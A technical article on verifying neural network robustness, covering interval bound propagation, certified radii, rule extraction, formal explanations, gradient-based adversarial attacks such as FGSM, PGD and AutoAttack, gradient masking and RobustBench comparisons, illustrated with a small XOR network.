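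Ordinary bisection took an average of 2.7 hours per image, so they ran queries at two values of ε at once. If the proof at the larger ε succeeds, the query at the smaller ε is unnecessary. A counterexample at the smaller ε likewise makes the query at the larger one unnecessary. This reduced the average wait to 1.9 hours but used 25% more processor time.

On test images, the average radius ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks. Each network also had at least one correctly classified test image with a proved radius of 0.011 or less. The radii had similar distributions on training and test images, with no statistically significant difference for any network.

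For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. If this shape held generally, a modest sample would be enough to estimate the whole distribution. But with about 100 images per network, the test could miss moderate deviations, and the pattern often disappeared in networks trained on attacked images. The log-normal shape is therefore a useful approximation for some small digit classifiers, but it needs to be checked before it is used elsewhere.

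Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius for each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Some images thus have relatively small radii on most networks, but an image's radius on one network is a poor guide to its radius on another.

The results are less complete for harder tasks. For a seven-layer network that classifies German traffic signs, 63% of the test images had unresolved queries between the largest ε proved robust and the smallest ε with a counterexample. After adversarial training, the share rose to 85%, and the average gap between the two values rose from 0.010 to 0.029. For a similar CIFAR-10 network, the verifier could not resolve any query for 30% of the images before adversarial training and 62% after it. Conclusions about the shape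 of these distributions are much less certain than for the digit classifiers.

Radii also differ between classes. For three of the MNIST networks, Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the distributions of radii for all 45 pairs of digits, using 100 training and 100 test images of each digit. On test images, more than half of the pairs had p-values below 0.001, while chance alone would produce about two significant results at the 5% level. One network could also be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. An overall score can therefore hide low robustness in one class, which matters if some mistakes are more serious than others.

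For images of the digit 9, they also measured how much noise it takes to produce each wrong answer, and these distances often differed significantly too. In their traffic-sign example, reading a 130 km/h limit as a stop sign is much more dangerous than reading it as 120 km/h, so a separate radius for each wrong answer can be more useful than a single one.

### What ε means depends on the scale of the inputs

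A radius is meaningless without the units of the input. Bastani and colleagues used an ε of 20 on pixels from 0 to 255, which equals about 0.078 on the scale from 0 to 1 that Gowal and colleagues use.

If the XOR network's inputs are measured in millivolts instead of volts, dividing the first-layer weights by 1,000 gives the same classifier. Its true radius rises from 0.25 to 250, and IBP's certified radius at (1, 0) rises from 1/12 to about 83, but the network is no more robust. The certified radius is still one third of the true radius, because the larger input ranges and the smaller weights cancel in IBP's first layer.

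Preprocessing often changes the scale without anyone mentioning it. Many image classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, noise of 8/255, or about 0.031, on the original scale becomes about 0.125 after this step. Applying ε = 0.031 to the preprocessed values therefore tests only a quarter of the intended noise.

The largest ε in a study may be a poor guide to how robust its networks are compared with others. *VNN* (2023) considers noise up to 0.1 on MNIST, 0.01 on the CHB-MIT brain recordings and 0.2 on the MIT-BIH heart recordings. These upper limits were chosen separately for each dataset, so they don't show that the heart classifier tolerates 20 times as much noise as the brain classifier.

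In tables of mixed data, scaling also changes the shape of the box. Suppose a classifier uses age, from 20 to 80 years, and income, from 0 to 200,000 dollars. If both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 allows changes of 3 years and 10,000 dollars. If they are instead divided by standard deviations of 12 years and 20,000 dollars, the same ε allows only 0.6 years and 1,000 dollars, so the box is five times narrower in age and ten times narrower in income. Choosing a separate width for each feature, in its original units, keeps the box from depending on preprocessing.

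## Finding the input regions where the decision cannot change

A successful interval proof covers every input in a box, so it gives a rule that if each input value lies in its range, the network's answer is class C. A collection of such rules divides the input space into boxes where the class is constant and gaps where it may change. In the mid-1990s, Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* produced such rules with a method called validity interval analysis. Thrun wanted to turn trained networks into if-then rules that people could read, but each rule also certifies the robustness of the inputs inside its box.

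### Validity interval analysis

The method assigns a range to every unit, including the outputs, and looks for contradictions between the ranges. To prove that every input in a box gets class C, the method assumes that some input in the box gets a different class. This restricts the output to the other class's range. If no set of unit values fits all the ranges at once, the assumption is false and every input in the box gets class C.

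The search narrows the ranges one weight layer at a time. A forward phase tightens the bounds on the later units, as IBP does, and a backward phase tightens the bounds on the earlier ones. A linear program computes each new bound from the ranges of all units on both sides of the layer. Thrun used sigmoid units and inverted the sigmoid to turn a unit's output range into a range for its weighted sum. The same step works for ReLU, but if the output range includes zero, the sum can take any value up to the range's upper end.

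The XOR network at (1, 0) shows what the backward phase adds. With ε = 0.1, h₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and h₂ in [0, 0.2], and the IBP proof fails. Now assume that some input in the box gets the answer "same", so that h₁ − 2h₂ is at most 0.5. Then

h₁ ≤ 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.9

h₂ ≥ (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15, so x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.15

No input satisfies both conditions, so the whole box belongs to "different". With ε = 0.2, the first round only narrows the sum to between 1.05 and 1.3, but the second requires it to be at most 1.1 and at least 1.275, which is impossible. Three rounds are enough for ε = 0.24 and five for ε = 0.249. Each round doubles the upper limit's distance from 1.5 and halves the lower limit's, so the limits eventually cross for every ε below the true robust radius of 1/4.

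The method does so well here because the linear program for the first layer includes both hidden units, which share the same inputs. It still handles each weight layer separately, and Thrun warned that this makes the bounds too wide and can cause the method to miss correct rules. He also noted that running so many linear programs takes a lot of computation. Maire proved in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* (2000) that the refinement finishes in one run for networks with a single weight layer and converges at an exponential rate on average for deeper ones.

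### Growing boxes and splitting the input space

One of the two ways Thrun described to find rules starts from a single example, a box of zero width, and enlarges the box in small steps for as long as the proof succeeds. According to Zilke's thesis on rule extraction, the version in Thrun's 1993 technical report picks a random feature, widens its range by a random amount, and restores the old range if the check fails. One of the examples in that report was an XOR network.

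The other method starts from the whole input space, with rules such as "everything is in C". If a rule fails, the algorithm splits its box into smaller boxes and tests each one. Growing a box suits questions about a particular input, while splitting gives an overview of the whole space but takes a lot of computation when there are many features.

The XOR network's two inputs each range from 0 to 1, and this region can be divided into 81 equal squares. IBP proves that the class is constant in 45 of them. Of the other 36, 18 contain a class change. The remaining 18 do not, but IBP's bounds are too wide to prove it. All of these lie where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 and both hidden units are on. IBP therefore proves that the class is constant in six squares near (0, 0) but only one near (1, 1), although the region labelled "same" has the same size and shape at both corners.

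A finer grid reduces the undecided area but cannot eliminate it, because the class boundaries run diagonally and no finite number of upright boxes can fill the space next to a diagonal line. With 729 squares, 54 contain a class change, so even exact bounds would leave 7% of the area undecided, compared with 22% for 81 squares.

### The robot-arm experiment

Thrun tested the growing method on a network that computed the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of the arm's five joints. The network had five hidden units and learned from 8,192 examples. A configuration was safe if the tip stayed above the table the arm stood on. Thrun picked configurations at random and grew a new box around each one that no rule yet covered.

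| Rules found | Average share of the space per rule | Share covered by all rules together |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also wrote that 11 rules covered, on average, more than half of the space. This conflicts with his table, in which 100 rules cover 47.8%, unless he meant the best 11 rules rather than the first 11. The first ten rules added about 3 percentage points of coverage each, while the last 9,000 added about 0.0025 points each.

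The later rules were smaller because the remaining gaps lay closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe configurations. Near that boundary, a small change in the joint angles can put the tip below the table height, so only a small box can have a constant class. Small boxes can therefore indicate where decisions are fragile, but loose bounds or an unlucky order of growth can also stop a box early. Likewise, the uncovered 15.6% includes configurations that the search had not reached.

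A large box does not guarantee that every decision inside it is robust, either. From the joint angles (30°, 80°, 20°, 60°, −20°), Thrun obtained this rule:

if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, the configuration is safe.

The method had removed eight of the ten limits on the angles, and the rule covered 17.1% of the space. But the third angle was only 7.3° from its limit, so if all the angles may vary by the same amount, the rule proves that the decision cannot change within a radius of 7.3° around the original configuration. For a configuration with a third angle of 27°, the proven radius is only 0.3°.

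### A different width for each feature

The boxes in these rules can be wide in one feature and narrow in another. For the XOR network at (1, 0), let x₁ vary by up to ε₁ and x₂ by up to ε₂. IBP's lower bound on the score of "different" is then

1 − (ε₁ + ε₂) − 2(ε₁ + ε₂) = 1 − 3(ε₁ + ε₂).

The proof succeeds if ε₁ + ε₂ is below 1/6, although the class is constant for any sum below 1/2. The widths (0.08, 0.08), (0.15, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.15) all pass, but none of these boxes contains another. There is no single largest box because, near the limit, increasing one width requires reducing the other.

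The weights determine how much one width must shrink when the other grows. If both first-layer weights on x₁ were ten times as large, and the starting input were (0.1, 0) to match, the condition would be 10ε₁ + ε₂ < 1/6. A common width would then have to stay below 1/66, but separate widths could approach 1/120 and 1/12, giving a box with about three times the area. Sometimes it is better to match the widths to the expected errors than to maximize the area. If one sensor can be wrong by 0.02 and the other by 0.12, the original network's decision at (1, 0) passes the check with these widths. It would fail with a common width of 0.12, although the first sensor never makes such a large error.

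The box can also extend further on one side of an input than on the other. If the two inputs can decrease by a total of D and increase by a total of U, IBP requires D + 2U < 1/2. A box that grows only downwards can reach the true limit of 1/2, but one that grows only upwards stops at 1/4. The final box therefore depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the directions.

Since all boxes with ε₁ + ε₂ < 1/2 are safe, so is their union, the diamond |x₁ − 1| + |x₂| < 1/2, which no single box can describe. In *Explanation from Neural Networks*, Corbett-Clark (1998) called rules with upright boxes "intrinsically poor" at describing the boundaries that networks generate. He proposed rules based on the city-block distance to a typical example (the sum of the differences over all features). In two dimensions such a rule covers a diamond, which fits the XOR network exactly.

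Gradient descent can also choose the widths of the input ranges. *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic* (Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, 2003) describes an algorithm that starts from a point and sets a target range for each output, [0.5, 1] for the point's class and [0, 0.5] for the others. It then moves the ends of the input ranges to bring the computed output ranges closer to the targets, which expands the point into a box. Gradient descent does not guarantee that the box is a valid rule, but the interval bounds computed for the final box show whether it is.

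The experiments used four datasets with at most six inputs, with ten networks trained on each. On a dataset about balance scales, an average of 331 rules covered 74% of randomly chosen points at which exactly one output was active. A finer grid of starting points raised this to 83% with 746 rules. Growing more rules from uncovered points raised coverage to 95% but brought the total to 2,963 rules. For one network trained on data about liver disorders, a single rule covered 89% of the points. That network must have given the same answer on at least 89% of the points, so one rule covered so many because the classifier was very simple. The grid of starting points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the method impractical for images.

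### What the ranges of hidden units add

The ranges inside the network show which units stay on or off throughout a box. Around (1, 1) in the XOR network, both hidden units stay on and the score of "different" reduces to 2 − x₁ − x₂, so both inputs have the same effect on it. Around (0, 0), the second unit stays off and has no influence on the decision.

Unstable units can help to explain why a proof fails. At (1, 0), the first hidden unit is always on and the second is unstable. With ε₁ + ε₂ = 0.2, IBP's lower bound for "different" is 0.4. The first unit's range takes 0.2 off the central score of 1, and the second unit's takes 0.4. To test whether the instability is to blame, one can bound the two states separately and use each state's condition to narrow the first unit's range as well:

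- With the second unit off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 and the score is at least 0.8.
- With the second unit on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ at most 0.2. The score is at least 0.6.

Both bounds exceed 0.5, so the instability caused the failure. With ε₁ + ε₂ = 0.3, the bound in the "on" state is only 0.4 and the proof still fails, although the decision is stable. The remaining error comes from the dependency problem, which is also the only source of error at (1, 1). Unstable units are therefore possible causes to test, and the main cause of a failed proof may not be among them.

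Interval analysis does not show what caused the decision. A unit that is on throughout a box may have almost no effect on the scores, and a unit's computed range may be wide only because the bounds are loose. To find out what a unit contributes, one has to change its value and observe the output.

### Explanations with proofs

One can also ask which features must stay fixed to keep the decision from changing, rather than give every feature some tolerance. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) define an explanation as a set of features that, when held fixed, ensure that no change of up to ε in the other features alters the prediction. They call those other features irrelevant.

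The algorithm processes each feature once. It uses a verifier to check whether this feature and all those already classed as irrelevant can vary together by up to ε without changing the prediction. If the verifier proves that they can, the algorithm classes the feature as irrelevant too. Otherwise, it adds the feature to the explanation. In that case, a complete verifier also returns a counterexample, an input where changing this feature along with the irrelevant ones changes the prediction.

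An incomplete verifier such as IBP keeps the explanation sound but can make it too large. For the XOR network at (1, 0), the explanations contain these numbers of features:

| ε | With a complete verifier | With IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 |

Wu and colleagues measured the same effect on images. On handwritten digits with ε = 5%, a complete verifier produced explanations averaging 181 pixels and took 175 seconds per image. DeepPoly, the linear relaxation, took 106 seconds, but its explanations averaged 331 pixels. On traffic signs with ε = 0.5%, the sizes were much closer, at 357 pixels for the complete verifier and 385 for DeepPoly, and DeepPoly saved no time. The smaller ε probably explains this, because bounds are tighter in small boxes and the complete verifier rarely needs to search.

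The explanation also depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the features. With ε = 0.3 in the XOR network, the algorithm marks the first input it visits as irrelevant and keeps the other as the explanation, although the network treats both inputs identically. The result is minimal, meaning that no feature can be removed from it, but it is neither unique nor always the smallest possible. Wu and colleagues start with the pixels whose change affects the network's confidence least. On the digits, this gave explanations averaging 181 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. According to *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), their later system VeriX+ produces smaller explanations and computes them faster.

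"Irrelevant" is thus misleading if read causally. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method could reveal bias in a skin-disease classifier by including skin tone in an explanation. With a complete verifier, its inclusion would prove that, for some nearby input, a change in skin tone alone changes the diagnosis. But its absence would not rule out bias, because skin tone may leave the diagnosis unchanged only while other features stay fixed, as x₁ does in the XOR network.

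The explanations often include background pixels. A digit classifier may classify an image as a 2 partly because certain pixels are black, since white strokes there could turn the image into a 0 or a 3. Methods that select only the most prominent parts of an image can miss this. Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with one of these methods, Anchors, by placing Anchors' explanations over other images from the same dataset. The predicted class stayed the same across all 1,000 overlays for only 37% of the digit explanations and 15% of the traffic-sign explanations. Their reported 100% for VeriX is not directly comparable, because its proofs cover changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel, not a completely new background.

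Wu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with different values of ε and coloured each pixel of a handwritten 0 by the largest ε at which it was irrelevant. Some pixels could change by 100%, others by only 10% or 5%, and at 1% every pixel was irrelevant. The proofs do not cover a box that combines these separate widths. In the XOR network at (1, 0), for example, x₁ is irrelevant at ε = 0.4 if the algorithm visits it first, and both inputs are irrelevant at 0.2. A box with width 0.4 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂ allows a total change of 0.6 and contains a class change. To prove that a box is valid, one has to test all its widths together, as Thrun did.

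### How hard it is to check a set of rules

Many rule-extraction methods rely on sampling or approximation and don't prove that their rules are correct, so the rules need to be checked afterwards. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a set of box rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, like the robustness question. Like Katz and colleagues, he encodes a 3-SAT formula as a network. The rule "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true of this network exactly when the formula has no solution.

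The problem remains co-NP-complete for richer rules, including those with slanted boundaries, which would suit the XOR network, and those that require a certain number of conditions to hold. Thrun's method had already proved each rule as it found it, although Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. Because Thrun's method is incomplete, it may reject rules that are true.

Wurm also asks whether any network could obey all the rules in a set. This is co-NP-hard to decide for box rules, but if every rule has been proved for the same network, the answer is yes, because that network obeys them all. He then shows that a finite set of box rules, slanted rules or counting rules can fix a ReLU network's exact output everywhere only if that output is constant. If the output varies, one can change the function slightly inside some small region without breaking any rule. A finite set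 can be enough to fix the class labels, as with the XOR network, which outputs "different" exactly when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

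## How interval analysis differs from adversarial testing

An attack searches for a single input that the network classifies differently, while interval analysis bounds the class scores over the whole perturbation box. A weak attack therefore overestimates the network's robustness, and loose bounds underestimate it.

### Following the gradient

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the correct class's score falls relative to the others. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack keeps the weights fixed and instead adjusts the input to increase the loss, based on how the loss changes with each input value.

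The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, does this in one step. It needs the network's weights, an input, the correct class and ε.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Raise each coordinate by ε if its gradient is positive, lower it by ε if its gradient is negative, and leave it alone if its gradient is zero.
3. Run the network on the new input and check whether the class has changed.

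For a single weighted sum, FGSM finds the exact worst case, a change of ε times the total of the absolute weights, which is also the radius IBP computes. In a deeper network the two calculations differ. FGSM uses the slope of the whole network at the original input, so positive and negative effects cancel correctly, but it ignores every ReLU that switches on or off further out in the box. IBP allows for all of these switches but loses the cancellation.

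Because of those switches, a single step can go too far. In the XOR network, the input (0.1, 0.1) has the class "same", and the score of "different" rises with both inputs. With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves to (0.3, 0.3), where "different" has the higher score, 0.6. With ε = 0.9, it moves to (1, 1), where the class is "same" again. The attack therefore fails in the larger box, even though that box contains the counterexample found in the smaller one.

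Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead.

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the box.
2. Move each coordinate by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a coordinate has left its allowed range, put it back at the nearest end. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and stop early if the class changes.
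5. If it has not changed, begin again from another random point. Each new start is a restart.

With ε = 0.9 and steps of 0.09, PGD changes the class at (0.1, 0.1) on its second step. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses steps of ε/10, so a coordinate takes 10 steps to move from the centre of its range to the edge and 20 to cross the range.

A thorough attack takes much more computation than an interval check. Gowal and colleagues used 200 steps and 10 restarts, or up to 2,000 gradient calculations per image. Each calculation needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, while an interval check with IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

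### Attack ensembles

The result of PGD depends on the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Poor choices make the network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices by running a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for adversarial robustness.

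*LipShiFT* (2025) explains that two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that need no step size from the user. APGD-CE uses the ordinary training loss, and APGD-DLR uses a ratio of differences between scores. FAB searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. It needs only the network's scores, not its gradient.

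An image counts as robust against an ensemble of attacks only if it survives all of them, so the ensemble can give a lower accuracy than any single attack in it. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images and another succeeds on 35, including 10 on which the first failed. The network's accuracy is 60% under the first attack, 65% under the second, and 50% under the ensemble.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a fast training method on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Accuracy was 51.31% under PGD with 50 steps and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A one-step attack such as FGSM may be a poor guide to robustness. In the same paper, networks trained against FGSM with ε = 12/255 classified 80.23% of the unaltered images correctly, but none correctly under AutoAttack.

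### What success and failure establish

For both methods, only a success is conclusive. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the point it found. The XOR network shows the possible combinations of results, with FGSM starting from the original input:

| Input | ε | FGSM | IBP | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | finds nothing | proves stability | stable |
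| (1, 0) | 0.2 | finds nothing | fails | stable |
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | finds nothing | fails | unstable |
| (1, 0) | 0.3 | finds a class change | fails | unstable |

The two tests give the same results in both middle rows, but the true answers are opposite. The interval bounds are too loose at (1, 0), while at (0, 0) they are exact and the attack misses an adversarial example.

For a fixed network, the true robust accuracy over a whole test set lies between the certified and empirical figures. Better attacks can only lower the empirical figure, and better verifiers can only raise the certified one.

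### An attack that never moves

With ε = 0.3, the box around (0, 0) contains the point (0.3, 0.3). Its inputs add up to 0.6, so the score of "different" is 0.6, the score of "same" is 0.4, and the class changes from "same" to "different". PGD started at (0, 0) does not find this point, however many steps it takes.

The first hidden unit is max(0, x₁ + x₂), and its sum at (0, 0) is zero. ReLU has no single slope there, and software usually sets it to 0. The second unit is off, so its slope is also 0. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero in both coordinates, and the attack never moves the input. If the software used a slope of 1 instead, the attack would move directly toward (0.3, 0.3). At (−0.01, −0.01), however, the first unit's sum is negative, and the gradient is zero under either convention.

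Random starts help here. If the starting point is uniformly distributed over the box, the sum of its inputs is positive half the time, and the gradient then leads to (0.3, 0.3). Otherwise the first unit is off and the gradient is zero, so the attack doesn't move. Ten independent starts all fail with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

In a larger network, the part of the box from which an attack reaches a class change may be much smaller than half. If only one starting point in a thousand leads to a class change, ten random starts will miss it 99% of the time. The person running the attack doesn't know this fraction, so they can't use a failed attack to calculate the probability that the decision is stable.

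### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that a network's gradient gives little or no help in finding class changes that exist. The flat region around (0, 0) is one form of it. Multiplying both XOR scores by 200 produces another. Every input keeps its class, but the margin at (1, 0) grows from 1 to 200. The gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) is then proportional to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision, the number format that most neural network software uses. FGSM found a class change at (1, 0) with ε = 0.3 before the multiplication, but now it leaves the input unchanged.

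The interval result stays the same, because IBP's lower bound on the margin becomes 200(1 − 12ε), which is still positive exactly when ε is below 1/12. An attack can also avoid this kind of masking by following the gradient of the margin itself, which does not shrink. The ratio in APGD-DLR avoids the masking too, because multiplying all scores by the same number does not change the ratio.

Some published defences made networks look robust by disrupting the gradient. As Gowal and colleagues noted in 2018, many defences had aimed at one particular attack, and stronger attacks then broke them easily. An ensemble makes this harder to miss but does not rule it out. RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. For three networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the difference reverses the conclusion:

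| Change to an existing network | Before the change | After it, with AutoAttack | After it, with the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leaderboard's top network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse replaces small deviations from the average inside a trained network with the average, which makes the network flat at those places. The stronger attack used a smooth stand-in for this operation when computing gradients. For the third network, the attacker computed adversarial images on the original network and tried them on the modified one. In all three cases, AutoAttack's results suggested an improvement, but the best known attack gave a figure below that of the original network. The apparent gains therefore disappeared, though this doesn't prove that the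 changes did harm, since a better attack might lower the original figures too.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard and still gave the uncorrected figure of 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy.

Random search also revealed a weakness in k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, and 30 restarts of Square Attack together with one restart of APGD-CE reduced this to 7.40%.

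### Attacks and certificates in 2018

Gowal and colleagues illustrated the problem with a handwritten eight. With ε = 0.1, 200 steps of PGD with 10 restarts failed to find an image that the network misclassified. An exact search then found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two.

They also ran the same attack and an exact solver on several networks. The solver had ten minutes per image. If it and a simpler backup method both failed, the image counted as an error, so the verified error rates below may overstate the true error.

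| Network | Dataset and ε | Error without noise | Error under PGD | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP-trained | MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| Trained on attacks | MNIST, 0.3 | 0.70% | 3.73% | no useful bound |
| IBP-trained | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| Trained on attacks | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.33% | 75.95% | no useful bound |

The true robust error of the IBP-trained MNIST network lies between 6.12% and 8.05%. For the network trained on attacks, it lies between 3.73% and 100%, because the solver could not improve on the trivial bound in the time allowed. The second network may be more robust, but these results are not enough to determine that.

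On CIFAR-10, the IBP-trained network's error is at most 67.96% and the other network's error is at least 75.95%, so the IBP-trained network is more robust at this ε on these test images. This robustness came with a large loss of accuracy, since the network misclassifies half of the images even without noise.

This comparison doesn't show that training on intervals beats training on attacks in general. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who developed the attack-based method, had published a larger CIFAR-10 network with an error of 52.96%. They used only 20 PGD steps and no restarts, so that figure isn't comparable to the 75.95%. Under the same weak attack, Gowal and colleagues' large IBP-trained network had an error of 60.1%, so Madry's network did better. RobustBench now lists a network from Madry's paper with an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.04%, or an error of 55.96%.

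### The same comparison in 2026

On RobustBench, the best empirical robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 is 73.71%. It belongs to a network that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 and trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first.

Certified accuracy at the same ε is far lower. The highest figure in the 2026 comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%, for SortNet, which doesn't use ReLU. Its design limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input (a Lipschitz bound), which can be used to prove that a classification is robust. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats methods of this type as the leaders at 8/255. The best ReLU network in the comparison, which Melis and colleagues trained with a mixture of interval bounds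 and attacks, has a certified accuracy of 35.84%.

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had already reached a certified accuracy of 32.04%, so ReLU networks have gained less than four percentage points in eight years. Kaulen and colleagues systematically tuned four training methods, including plain IBP, and found that all four reach similar certified accuracies at this ε. They conclude that progress at larger values of ε has stalled. Empirical robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack, rose much faster over the same period, from 44.04% for the network from Madry's paper to 73.71%.

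### What the gap contains

The two leading figures, 73.71% and 40.39%, are 33.32 percentage points apart. Let A be the true robust accuracy of the attack-trained network and B that of SortNet. Then

73.71 − 40.39 = (73.71 − A) + (A − B) + (B − 40.39).

The first term comes from missed attacks, the second from the difference between the networks, and the third from loose bounds. Nobody knows A or B, but B cannot exceed 54.84 because SortNet classifies only 54.84% of the images correctly without noise. Loose bounds therefore account for at most 14.45 points. The remaining points, at least 18.87, must come from missed attacks on one network or from real differences between the two.

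Real differences between the networks probably account for most of the gap. The attack-trained network classifies 93.68% of the unaltered images correctly, and it also differs in design and training data. For many well-tested networks on RobustBench, stronger attacks have changed the AutoAttack figure by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, but this is evidence about the attacks people have tried and does not give a lower bound on A.

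Testing one network with both methods allows a direct comparison. Melis and colleagues did this for networks trained to be certifiable. They also attacked the teacher networks used in that training, which had the same architecture but had been trained using attacks alone.

| Dataset and ε | Teacher under AutoAttack | Certifiable network under AutoAttack | Certifiable network, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
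| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, less than 1% of the images survive the attack but are not proved robust. RobustBench includes a similar case, a small certifiably trained network with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proved accuracy. On MNIST, the number of images proved robust for the certifiable network is slightly higher than the number that survive the attack on the teacher, so the certifiable network is certainly more robust on this test set, though only by a narrow margin.

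Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. The result shows that these networks are hard to verify, but ten images are too few to show that the true share of provable images is close to zero. If a quarter of all images were provable, ten random ones would still include none about 6% of the time.

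Loose bounds can still explain a large gap when the verifier is fast. Kaulen and colleagues list two published results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP, another mixture of interval bounds and attacks. At ε = 2/255, a fast linear relaxation certified 51.35% of the images, while a complete verifier certified 63.24%. After they retrained the network with the published settings, its accuracy under attack was 68.76%. The gap between that accuracy and the fast verifier's result is about 17 points, of which about 12 come from the choice of verifier.

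Attacks and certificates can rank two networks in opposite orders. Melis and colleagues compared their method with CC-DIST, which transfers a teacher's robustness through its internal features, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). Its true robust accuracy could be above or below that of the other network, so a paper that reported only one of the two measures would not have had enough evidence to call either network more robust.

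### The case for each method

Attacks work on almost any model. PGD needs a gradient, and Square Attack needs only the scores, so neither depends on which activation functions the network uses or how tight its interval bounds are. The leaderboard can therefore include very large networks for which nobody has a useful certificate. A successful attack also returns an actual input, whereas a failed interval proof returns only bounds. An engineer can look at that input, judge whether the change matters, and add it to the training data.

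The drawback of adversarial testing is that the result depends on the attacker's skill and effort. A weak attack overstates robustness, which benefits anyone who wants a defence to look good. Testing less for legitimate reasons, such as limited computing resources, can also overstate it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks for this reason, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

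A proof covers every attack in the box, including those that nobody has invented yet. A poor verifier errs on the safe side by understating robustness. For a large network with ordinary training, however, the certified accuracy is often too low to be useful, and an attack is then the only practical test.

### Bracketing the true radius

The certified radius is a lower limit on an input's true robust radius. To find an upper limit, one runs PGD with random restarts in a fairly large box around the input until it finds a point that the network misclassifies. This point is often at the edge of the box and further from the input than necessary, so one moves it back in a straight line towards the input for as long as the network still misclassifies it. The upper limit is the largest difference in any coordinate between the final point and the input.

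At (1, 0) in the XOR network, an attack with ε = 0.5 reaches (0.5, −0.5), which is classified as "same". Moving this point back toward (1, 0) shows that the class changes at (0.75, −0.25), so the true radius is at most 0.25. IBP proves stability only below 1/12, which leaves the range from about 0.083 to 0.25 undecided. At (0, 0), an attack from a random starting point with a positive coordinate sum reaches (0.5, 0.5), and moving this point back toward (0, 0) shows that the class changes at (0.25, 0.25). IBP proves stability for every ε below 0.25, so the true radius there is exactly 0.25.

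## Worst-case bounds and random noise

An interval certificate covers every noise pattern in the perturbation box, however improbable. If even one pattern in a billion changes the class, no sound method can certify the box. Failure to certify the box therefore does not show how often noise would cause an error. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) propose measuring this frequency directly, as the probability that randomly drawn noise changes the class. This probability depends on the noise's distribution as well as its maximum size.

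### The same box with different noise

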